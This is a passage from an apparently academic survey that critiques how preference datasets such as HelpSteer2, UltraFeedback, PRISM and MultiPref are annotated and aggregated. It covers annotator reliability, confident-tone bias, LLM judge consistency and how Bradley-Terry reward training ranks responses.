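Coherence ratings look like the crowded scale described in the previous section, with a mean of 3.64 out of 4 and a standard deviation of only 0.65. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models no longer have difficulty writing coherently, and they think this is why coherence now predicts helpfulness less well.

The narrow range of coherence ratings also explains much of their low kappa. The kappas and standard deviations imply that two annotators of the same response typically differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points on coherence and by 0.8 to 0.9 on helpfulness, depending on whether the published standard deviations describe single or averaged ratings. So annotators are about as close on coherence as on helpfulness, even though coherence has the lower kappa.

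The standard deviation of helpfulness, by contrast, rose from 0.98 in HelpSteer to 1.27 in HelpSteer2, even though averaging over three annotators should by itself make scores vary less. One likely reason is that HelpSteer2's responses came from models of very different strength, whereas a single model wrote all of HelpSteer's. The filtering may also have contributed, since responses that divide annotators tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, and removing them leaves a larger share of very good and very bad ones. Aggregate scores therefore don't always bunch together once models become good.

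Although scores vary widely across the dataset, about 29% of the training pairs had tied helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues discarded these ties when they turned the training set into pairwise labels, which left 7,221 of about 10,150 pairs.

The correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943, so high that annotators may not have rated two different things. Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy matters more to overall helpfulness when almost every response is coherent. They may be right, but the guidelines also make the two ratings overlap. A response gets full marks for correctness only if it includes every necessary detail and completes the user's task, and such a response could hardly be unhelpful. The guidelines also describe helpfulness as the overall quality rating.

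Annotators' errors probably add to the correlation. In HelpSteer, the same person rated both the helpfulness and the correctness of a response. Those ratings may have been about as reliable as the first ones collected for HelpSteer2, where kappa was about 0.47 for each aspect. If so, and if an annotator's errors on the two aspects were independent, the ratings could not have correlated at more than about 0.47, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual correlation was 0.85. If the ratings were that unreliable, a large part of the correlation came from annotators who rated a response too high or too low on both aspects at once.

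Wang and colleagues reported that the four other aspects in HelpSteer together accounted for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and took this as a sign that these aspects give a comprehensive picture of what makes a response helpful. But correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (0.8525²), and coherence, complexity and verbosity together add about 0.3 percentage points. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89%.

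### The weights behind the bicycle scores

The composite score that Wang and colleagues call "goodness" is

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The combined score was computed from the reward model's predictions of each aspect. It was used to pick the best and worst of ten responses to a prompt as training pairs, and as the reward in reinforcement learning. Coherence has 24% of the total weight, but its influence on a ranking also depends on how much the coherence score varies.

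The annotators' ratings show how large the difference is. The variance of the first two terms together is

0.65² × 1.27² + 0.8² × 1.27² + 2 × 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.943 × 1.27² = 0.68 + 1.03 + 1.58 = 3.29

which gives a standard deviation of 1.81. The coherence term has a standard deviation of 0.45 × 0.65, or 0.29. For coherence to vary as much as the other two terms combined, its weight would have to be about 2.8.

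The dataset's paper doesn't report the correlation between correctness and coherence, but it must lie between 0.18 and 0.76, given how each correlates with helpfulness. Anywhere in that range, the composite correlates at 0.99 with its first two terms combined. If the missing correlation is near the middle of the range, the composite correlates at about 0.98 with helpfulness alone. Over the whole dataset, then, combining the three aspects produces nearly the same ranking as using helpfulness alone.

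Coherence can still decide a close comparison. If one of three annotators lowers a response's coherence rating by a point, the composite drops by 0.15, which is enough to reverse the order of two responses whose other ratings are nearly equal. The two egg answers were this close, and many other pairs in HelpSteer2 probably are too, given how many tie on helpfulness. A developer who wanted coherence to count for more could divide each aspect's ratings by their standard deviation before weighting them. That would also magnify the errors in the coherence ratings, which account for a large share of the variance in those ratings.

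### Choosing weights on a benchmark

Wang and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks in chat, safety and reasoning, each with one preferred and one rejected response. They also used RewardBench as the main test of their reward models.

Ordinary overfitting is probably a minor problem. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so only two free parameters are fitted to almost 3,000 pairs. One of these, the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the correctness weight, barely matters because the two aspects are so similar. On the annotators' ratings, the weighted sum of the two aspects correlates at 0.999 with the sum obtained by swapping their weights, 0.65 and 0.8.

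A more serious problem is how to interpret the weights. They reflect what distinguishes the two responses in a RewardBench pair, and a benchmark with more creative writing and less reasoning might have led to different weights. They were never fitted to people's trade-offs, so a weight of 0.8 on correctness doesn't show that people would accept a somewhat confusing answer to avoid a wrong one. If RewardBench's preferred responses share a bias, the weights will tend to build it into the target, which will raise accuracy on RewardBench. A good score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the composite measures helpfulness.

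A developer could avoid the circularity by fitting the weights to predict people's direct choices between two responses from the differences in their aspect ratings, then testing the weights on other prompts with other annotators. This would be possible with HelpSteer2, since the same team later collected pairwise labels for it.

### Two overall scores from GPT-4

UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, has ratings from an LLM judge instead of human annotators. For *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, seeing all four responses together. Separately, it looked at each response alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

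Each response therefore has two aggregate scores, the average of its four aspect ratings and GPT-4's own overall score. To compare them, Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on each, adding the same human preference data to both. They measured pairwise accuracy on four sets of human judgements:

| Test set | Aspect average | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.0% | 71.0% |
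| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.2% | 62.0% |
| OpenAI Summarization | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 73.7% | 73.6% |

The two scores lead to noticeably different results only on WebGPT, a set of answers to factual questions. It is also the only one of the four test sets with no counterpart in the training data. On the other three, over 400,000 pairs of human preference data may have hidden any difference between the two scores.

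This result doesn't establish that rating aspects separately works better than asking for one overall score, because GPT-4 was given all four responses when it rated the aspects and only one when it gave the overall score. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that including the other responses may have kept GPT-4's scoring consistent, which would produce the same result. The experiment would need overall scores given with all four responses in view to distinguish between these explanations.

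The UltraFeedback paper also compares GPT-4's choices with those of three student annotators on 400 pairs of responses. For each pair, the students could choose either response or a tie. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other, and with their majority 68.6% of the time. However, only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the check covered GPT-4's choices between responses, not the four aspect ratings or their average.

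In UltraFeedback's equal-weight average too, a high rating on one aspect can offset a low rating on another. A response rated 1 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else averages 4.0, so a confident fabrication can get the same score as a decent answer.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, describe an UltraFeedback label that is plainly wrong. The prompt asks for a short answer naming the singer of a song in the film *Overboard*. The only correct response, "LaVern Baker", scored 2.75. A response that named Cher and then moved to an unrelated question scored 3.25. It is unclear from the averages alone whether GPT-4 got the fact wrong or its ratings for other aspects outweighed its ratings for truthfulness.

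Lee and colleagues found this case by comparing UltraFeedback's scores with each response's similarity to a reference answer from GPT-4o. They measured agreement with cosine similarity, which can overstate agreement when all the numbers are positive. For the four responses about the song, it is 0.67, which looks like moderate agreement, but the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.17. Cosine similarity also tends to be low when some responses are much closer to the reference answer than others, so it may flag many labels that are fine.

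The researchers tested whether the flagged labels were worse by training models twice on the 1% of prompts with the lowest agreement, once with UltraFeedback's labels and once with labels based on the reference answers. Models trained on the new labels did better on six of eight measures, but mostly by small margins. On the 1% of prompts with the highest agreement, the new labels led to better results on four of eight. This is weak evidence that the method finds bad labels in bulk, and it doesn't provide an error rate for UltraFeedback as a whole.

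### The same average in 2026

Developers still use this method. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for building preference datasets in which 30 open models respond to each prompt and an LLM judge rates responses from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four aspects. The judge now rates each response independently. The response with the higher average becomes the preferred one in each pair, and these pairs are used to train reward models and chat models.

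Because the label leaves out the size of the gap, the developer's choice of pairs matters a lot. Melikidze and colleagues compared several ways of choosing two of the 30 responses. Their two new methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and chat models trained on those pairs gained 0.12 to 0.13 in average benchmark score (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.05 for random pairs. Two older methods that tend to pick two strong responses produced gains of only about 0.02, and reward models trained on their pairs also did worse than those trained on random ones. The researchers attribute this to noisier comparisons between similarly strong answers, which fits the low label accuracy that measurement theory predicts for close pairs.

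Lee and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. When they split UltraFeedback into thirds, the prompts whose four responses varied most in quality usually made the worst training data, and prompts with consistently good responses made the best. The two results may be compatible, because Melikidze and colleagues' best methods pair a strong response with a weak one, which means the preferred response is still good. Four responses can vary widely in quality even when none is good, and the preferred response is then only the least bad of them.

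## What moves an annotator's score and whether it repeats

In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness were so close that annotators may have recorded one impression twice. Researchers can investigate this by changing something that shouldn't affect a rating, such as a response's tone, and checking whether the rating changes. They can also ask the same annotator the same question again.

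### Which errors lower an overall score

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran two experiments with the language models of that year. The error rates don't describe current systems, but the experiments were mainly about the raters.

In the first experiment, crowdworkers judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, written by four language models or by people. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group answered yes or no to questions about ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, refusals and inconsistency with the request (for example, a summary that changes what the article said).

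Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowers the overall score by predicting the scores from the error labels with a lasso regression, which penalises large weights and sets weak ones to zero. Six error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, and factual mistakes and inconsistency had much smaller ones, although annotators marked factual mistakes in about 6% of texts and refusals in about 2%.

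We can conclude little from the four zero weights, because those errors were rare and the penalty shrinks the weights of rare errors most. In the usual form of the method, an error that occurs in 1% of texts must lower the score by about one point to get a nonzero weight, with the penalty of 0.01 used here and roughly uncorrelated errors. The penalty also shrinks the weight of refusal more than that of factual mistakes, so it can't explain why refusal had the larger weight.

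Noisy labels might explain some of the low weight on factual mistakes. Annotators agreed closely about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less about factual mistakes (0.64), and mislabelled texts shrink a weight much as they weaken a correlation. The low weight therefore doesn't show that people don't mind false statements, because they may not have noticed them. Either way, the overall score is a weak guide to whether a text is true.

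The error labels also reflected annotators' general impressions. As an attention check, the researchers included responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly rated these lower than the other response more than 97% of the time, but they also marked more factual mistakes and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the prompt. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it may also have affected the HelpSteer ratings.

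Checking for errors also influences the overall score. The annotators who checked for errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than did the scores of people who had never seen the list of errors. Asking about specific aspects before the overall rating may therefore change what that rating measures.

### Confident answers

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added an instruction, hidden from annotators, that asked the model to sound cautious and uncertain, sound authoritative, use simple words as if talking to a child, or use technical language like an expert. Five models wrote 1,500 responses, some without such an instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex the responses were. Because a change of tone can change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers also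 checked 300 responses themselves.

| Instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

These figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of responses.

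Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers in every condition. They reported errors at a little over half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. As responses became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer errors while the researchers reported more. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels would learn to give higher scores to the responses that the researchers found least accurate.

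The researchers' percentages come from only about 50 to 60 responses per condition. The 24.6% is probably 14 responses out of 57 and the 12.5% is probably 6 out of 48, so that difference could be chance. The gap between the crowd and the researchers grew from 5.4 points in cautious responses to 22.3 in assertive ones, which is harder to dismiss. But the researchers knew what effect they were looking for, and the tone of a response would have been obvious to them.

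Hosking and colleagues found that assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Good answers may sound more confident, so the correlations don't show that a confident tone raises a score. Cautious responses got the lowest quality scores, but they were also shorter and contained more refusals. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that training on preferences increases assertiveness, because the models' training also differed in other ways.

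Later work suggests that confident wording deserves little trust. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of 0.064 between how assertive a model's wording was and how certain the model was internally. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern beyond English, although relying on an answer is not the same as giving it a high preference score.

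An annotator who mistakes a confident falsehood for a fact will probably rate it too highly on both helpfulness and correctness, so the close match between those two scores in HelpSteer2 doesn't show that its annotators weren't swayed by confident wording.

### Preferences that may not exist

Many questions in preference datasets have no correct answer, and the annotator may not have an opinion on them. Ghafouri and colleagues take this concern from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political question months apart, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly. Many seemed to have answered just to be cooperative.

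Ghafouri and colleagues sort judgements into four categories. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person scored the same text more than once.

| Category | What lies behind the score | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the form requires an answer | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" |
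| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention or a misunderstanding of the task | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeats the prompt |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

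They propose four consistency tests to tell the categories apart. A developer can show the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of two responses, or compare the annotator's answers to different items about the same value. Scores that change over time suggest a non-attitude, and scores that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. If reversing the order changes the scores, the annotator may not be reading carefully.

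The researchers couldn't determine the category from these tests alone, since all the examples above fail the first one. They also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

PRISM compared scores that the same annotator gave on very similar prompts, and found that they differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. But in 71 of the 136, the texts weren't identical, nearly always because the responses differed, so the annotator may simply have liked one response more. An appendix gives a much higher count at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs, so it is unclear whether a fifth or more than half of such pairs are inconsistent.

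Ghafouri and colleagues then kept the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model all matched. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Since every case involved a change of at least 15 points, these shares don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers used the type of content to help decide the category, and all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk ended up as non-attitudes. They also didn't account for what else the annotator had just read, and a greeting might deserve a different score next to a better one.

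In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared ratings of prompts with similar meanings. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to increase a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdowns.

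A single researcher judged three pairs to be equivalent. In 281 comparisons across these pairs, the two ratings differed by 15 points or less 70.8% of the time and by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The average ratings for the reactor pair were 79.6 and 64.7, so annotators as a group may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't.

Averages over many people can be far more stable than these individual scores. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) had 30 new participants judge the same 30 items with slightly different wording, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original averages. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, reports correlations of about 0.97 between random halves of its data. Neither result shows that individual annotators would give the same scores again.

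### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If the two halves contribute equally to the overall mean, removing the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

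To label the prompts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the labels of 17 prompts compared with drawing from the whole group, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%.

It also doesn't compare the result with removing the same number of annotators at random. This matters much more for the labels than for the means, because the reported t-statistic of 5.31 implies that the means of two random halves would typically differ by less than 3 points. If 52 of 100 annotators rate a prompt above 50, removing 50 annotators at random switches the majority label to "not harmful" more than a quarter of the time. A dataset with many contested prompts would therefore have many flipped labels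 whichever annotators were removed. Without a random comparison, we can't tell how many of the flips are due to inconsistency.

A more serious problem is that the inconsistency measure doesn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt. It is a ratio calculated for each annotator and each theme, such as child harm or privacy:

inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random set of the annotator's ratings

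Suppose a theme has five prompts that range from mild to appalling. One annotator rates them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, and another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If the expected variance is 1,000 for both, their ratios of observed to expected variance are 0.01 and 0.80. By this measure the second annotator is much less consistent, but they may only be distinguishing prompts that the first treats alike, and they might give exactly the same ratings a week later.

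The second annotator also has a much lower average, 60 compared with 94, so removing annotators like this one raises the mean harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and mean harm rating, and concluded that unstable judgements are biased towards leniency. The correlation could come partly from how they measured inconsistency.

Repeated items would give a more direct answer, and the researchers recommend showing annotators 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank careful annotators. Someone whose true repeat rate is 75% could easily score between 55% and 95% on 20 repeats.

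### When one response is clearly better

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF judgements are probably stable, particularly when one response is clearly better than the other. They worry more about abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They did so for 73.9% of pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

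If each judgement matches a person's settled preference with probability q, and the errors on the two occasions are independent, then ignoring ties,

agreement on repeat = q² + (1 − q)²

This gives a q of about 0.85 for the strong preferences and 0.71 for the slight ones. The higher value for strong preferences supports the concession, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. Even the strong preferences were far from perfectly repeatable. A strong personal preference is also not quite the same as a difference in quality that almost anyone would notice, such as the difference between a correct answer and a wrong one.

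Annotators seemed more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their ratings never changed by more than one point. But two ratings picked at random would be that close about half the time, and similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

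### The same answer to a different question

An annotator can pass every consistency test and still measure the wrong construct, because "helpful" means different things to different people. For example, annotators looking for information might give response P a 4 and response Q a 2, while those looking for emotional support give P a 1 and Q a 4, and both groups might give the same ratings a month later.

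If half the annotators are looking for information, Q wins 3.0 to 2.5. If 70% are, P wins 3.1 to 2.6. The result depends on whom the developer recruited, even though nobody's rating has changed.

If groups of annotators understand a word like "helpful" differently, their scores lack what psychologists call measurement invariance, which requires a question to work the same way for different groups. Repeating the question can't reveal the problem because each person's interpretation stays the same. A developer could instead interview annotators about what they think "helpful" means. They could also use differential item functioning analysis, which compares people from different groups who have similar overall scores, to find items on which the groups still differ.

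The developer may need a reward model that represents different views if annotators keep disagreeing about values, but needs better guidelines if they disagree about what a word means.

### LLM judges on repeated trials

A developer can ask an LLM judge the same question many times at little cost. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 pairs of responses. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and separately scored every response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation, which here estimates the reliability of a single score, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

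These figures depend on the responses as well as the judges. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and the average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the noise stayed the same but the true quality of the responses had a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability would be about 0.92.

In the comparisons, a single run disagreed with the judge's own majority verdict 13.6% of the time. The rate averaged 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and setting it to zero reduced the overall rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

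Averaging five scores would raise the reliability to about 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.94 for GPT-4.1-mini, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. But averaging doesn't remove the effects of the instructions' wording or the choice of judge. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges gave the same verdict on only 22 of the 29 questions.

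A model judge can also score consistently while agreeing only weakly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 responses three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average ratings of nine human annotators at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively.

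Random error in the human ratings can't explain such low correlations, because the nine-person average had a reliability of 0.996. The responses came from a small version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the result may not hold for better responses or stronger judges. More runs of these two judges would hardly help, though, since their first three were nearly identical.

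## What averaging over annotators removes

Two annotators can disagree even if each would repeat their own answer a month later. An average or a majority vote discards that disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recovered the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and examined the pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed.

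### How often annotators split

In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 response pairs and recorded a significant preference, a slight preference or a tie. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted one helpfulness rating from the other, counting a difference of 1 as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. They used about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, including those the developers had filtered out of the public release.

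"Diverging Preferences" defines a pair as diverging if annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has a significant preference, so two slight preferences in opposite directions are not enough. Annotators diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

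These shares alone don't show that people want different things. Suppose all annotators have the same preference but each records it correctly only 85% of the time, roughly the rate that the repeated comparisons in the previous section implied for strong preferences. Three annotators would then split on 38% of pairs, and four on 48%. Requiring a significant preference would lower both figures, but error alone could produce a large share of the observed splits. Pairs with more annotators also split more often, which may explain part of the difference between the two datasets, since most HelpSteer2 responses had only three annotators.

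Agreement on preferences was low, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure covers all the annotators and measures agreement about the difference between two responses, so it is not directly comparable to the 0.791 that HelpSteer2's developers published for helpfulness, which describes filtered ratings of single responses.

Taking a difference lowers agreement by itself. Subtraction removes whatever the two responses have in common, such as an easy prompt that both answer well, but keeps the errors in both ratings. If one rating has reliability R, the true qualities of the two responses correlate at c, and the errors are independent, the reliability of the difference is

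R_diff = R(1 − c) / (R(1 − c) + 1 − R)

The earliest HelpSteer2 ratings had a kappa of 0.465. If we treat that as R, a correlation of 0.27 between the two responses would lower agreement on preferences to 0.39. The same correlation would lower the filtered 0.791 only to 0.73. On these assumptions, removing dissenting annotators explains most of the gap between 0.791 and 0.39, and switching from ratings to preferences explains a small part.

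### What the disagreements were about

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten possible causes. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes had a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is moderate for a task with so many possible answers.

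| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

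The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. One MultiPref prompt asks whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53. In HelpSteer2, a user asks the system to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in prose, and the other shows a command prompt. Refusals matter more in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset designed to elicit harmful answers.

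Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and not from annotator error. Their coding gives this some support, since it shows that a reasonable person could have chosen either response in many of these pairs. But they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators, and they coded only diverging pairs. Two responses to the same prompt often differ in length, so coders might have marked length as a plausible cause of disagreement in 44% of the agreed pairs too. Coding a sample of agreed pairs as well, without knowing which pairs were agreed and which diverging, would have shown whether differences in length or format are more common when annotators disagree.

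The percentages are uncertain. Even if the 24% for errors comes from 100 pairs, the true share could easily be anywhere from 16% to 34%. Errors can also be hard to separate from differences in taste, as when one annotator overlooks a mistake and another notices it but thinks it minor.

### One score for a divided pair

A majority vote gives a pair of responses the same label whether three annotators agreed or split two to one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models treat these two kinds of pairs differently. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on each dataset and measured the gap between the two responses' scores on 500 held-out examples.

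A regression model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart on pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice. The gap was 1.22 on pairs where annotators' preferences diverged, and 1.34 on those with significant preferences on both sides. So the model favoured one response almost as firmly when annotators disagreed sharply as when they agreed. Even on pairs that most annotators called a tie, the gap was 0.86. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the researchers always subtracted the lower score from the higher, so any noise in the scores produces a positive gap.

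Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't solve the problem. It made the MultiPref model less confident in general. The average probability it gave to the response it favoured fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties. A single score per response can't distinguish indifference from division anyway. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores together both when four annotators call a pair a tie and when two strongly prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other.

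How much this matters depends on what the scores are used for. In best-of-n selection, the size of the gap between scores doesn't matter, and it is reasonable to choose a response that three in four people prefer. In reinforcement learning, larger differences in reward can push the language model harder towards one style, even when a quarter of users dislike it.

LLM judges show a similar pattern. On MultiPref, a judge using a standard comparison prompt named a winner for 73.8% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often, for 57.3% of diverging pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones.

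### What pairwise training recovers

If annotators differ, training on their pooled pairwise labels has to combine their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training combines them by ranking responses according to their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The result covers hidden context in general, meaning anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model can't see, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed.

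The proof starts from the minimum of the loss. Let p(a, c) be the share of annotators who prefer response a to response c. Without regularisation, the scores that minimise the loss satisfy

Σ logistic(r_a − r_c) = Σ p(a, c)

for every response a, where both sums run over all the other responses c. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Predicted wins rise with a response's score, so a response with more actual wins must end up with a higher score.

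A ranking by wins can differ from a ranking by average rating. In this example, adapted from Siththaranjan and colleagues, ten annotators rate three responses from 0 to 10, and each prefers whichever response they rated higher:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1 to 6 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Annotators 7 to 9 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Annotator 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average rating | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Wins | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
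| Bradley-Terry score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

Regression on the ratings would score A far above B and C. Bradley-Terry training ranks B first, because nine of the ten annotators prefer B to C, whereas only six prefer A to B and C. The fitted model gives B a 54% chance of being preferred to A, although six of the ten annotators prefer A. The result would be the same if those six had rated A 4 instead of 10, because Bradley-Terry training uses only which response each annotator prefers.

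Ignoring how strongly people feel can be good or bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so pairwise training teaches the chatbot to leave it out, even though the information matters a lot to the few who need it. Averaging ratings could favour including it, but also gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme ratings, which they note could be dangerous.

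Collecting more comparisons can't recover the average difference in ratings between two responses. Suppose half of a population rates response D 3 points above response E and the other half rates it 1 point below, so D is ahead by 1 point on average. If the gaps are instead 1 point above and 3 points below, D is behind by 1 point on average. Annotators choose D half the time in both cases, so no method that uses only their choices can distinguish the two populations.

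Average ratings and wins give the same order if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, as in the simple model where each rating is true quality plus random error. The two orders can differ when some responses divide people and others don't. In the table, annotators' ratings of A range from 0 to 10, while everyone gives C a 2.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data, a model free to give each response any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all possible pairs. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so the Borda winner is the majority's choice. In that dataset, an effect like the one in the table could arise only from what a model carries over from one prompt to another, which the proof doesn't cover.

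A Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the six who like A falsely said they preferred C to B, B's wins would fall from 1.3 to 1.1 and A would come first. Contractors who see one pair at a time have little opportunity to do this, but users rating a product they rely on might have more.

### Predicting a spread of judgements

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional reward models as a way to detect hidden context. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The standard deviation is meant to represent how much people differ about the response, which doesn't shrink to zero with more data. If annotators prefer A, the loss is

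loss = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction is large when the means are far apart compared with the spread.

The experiment used comparisons made under two different instructions, half asking which response was more helpful and half which was more harmless. The model's means explained 53% of the variance in its reward distributions when it was trained on the mixed data, compared with 89% when it was trained only on the helpfulness labels and 77% only on the harmlessness labels. The lower figure for the mixed data indicated that some information was missing.

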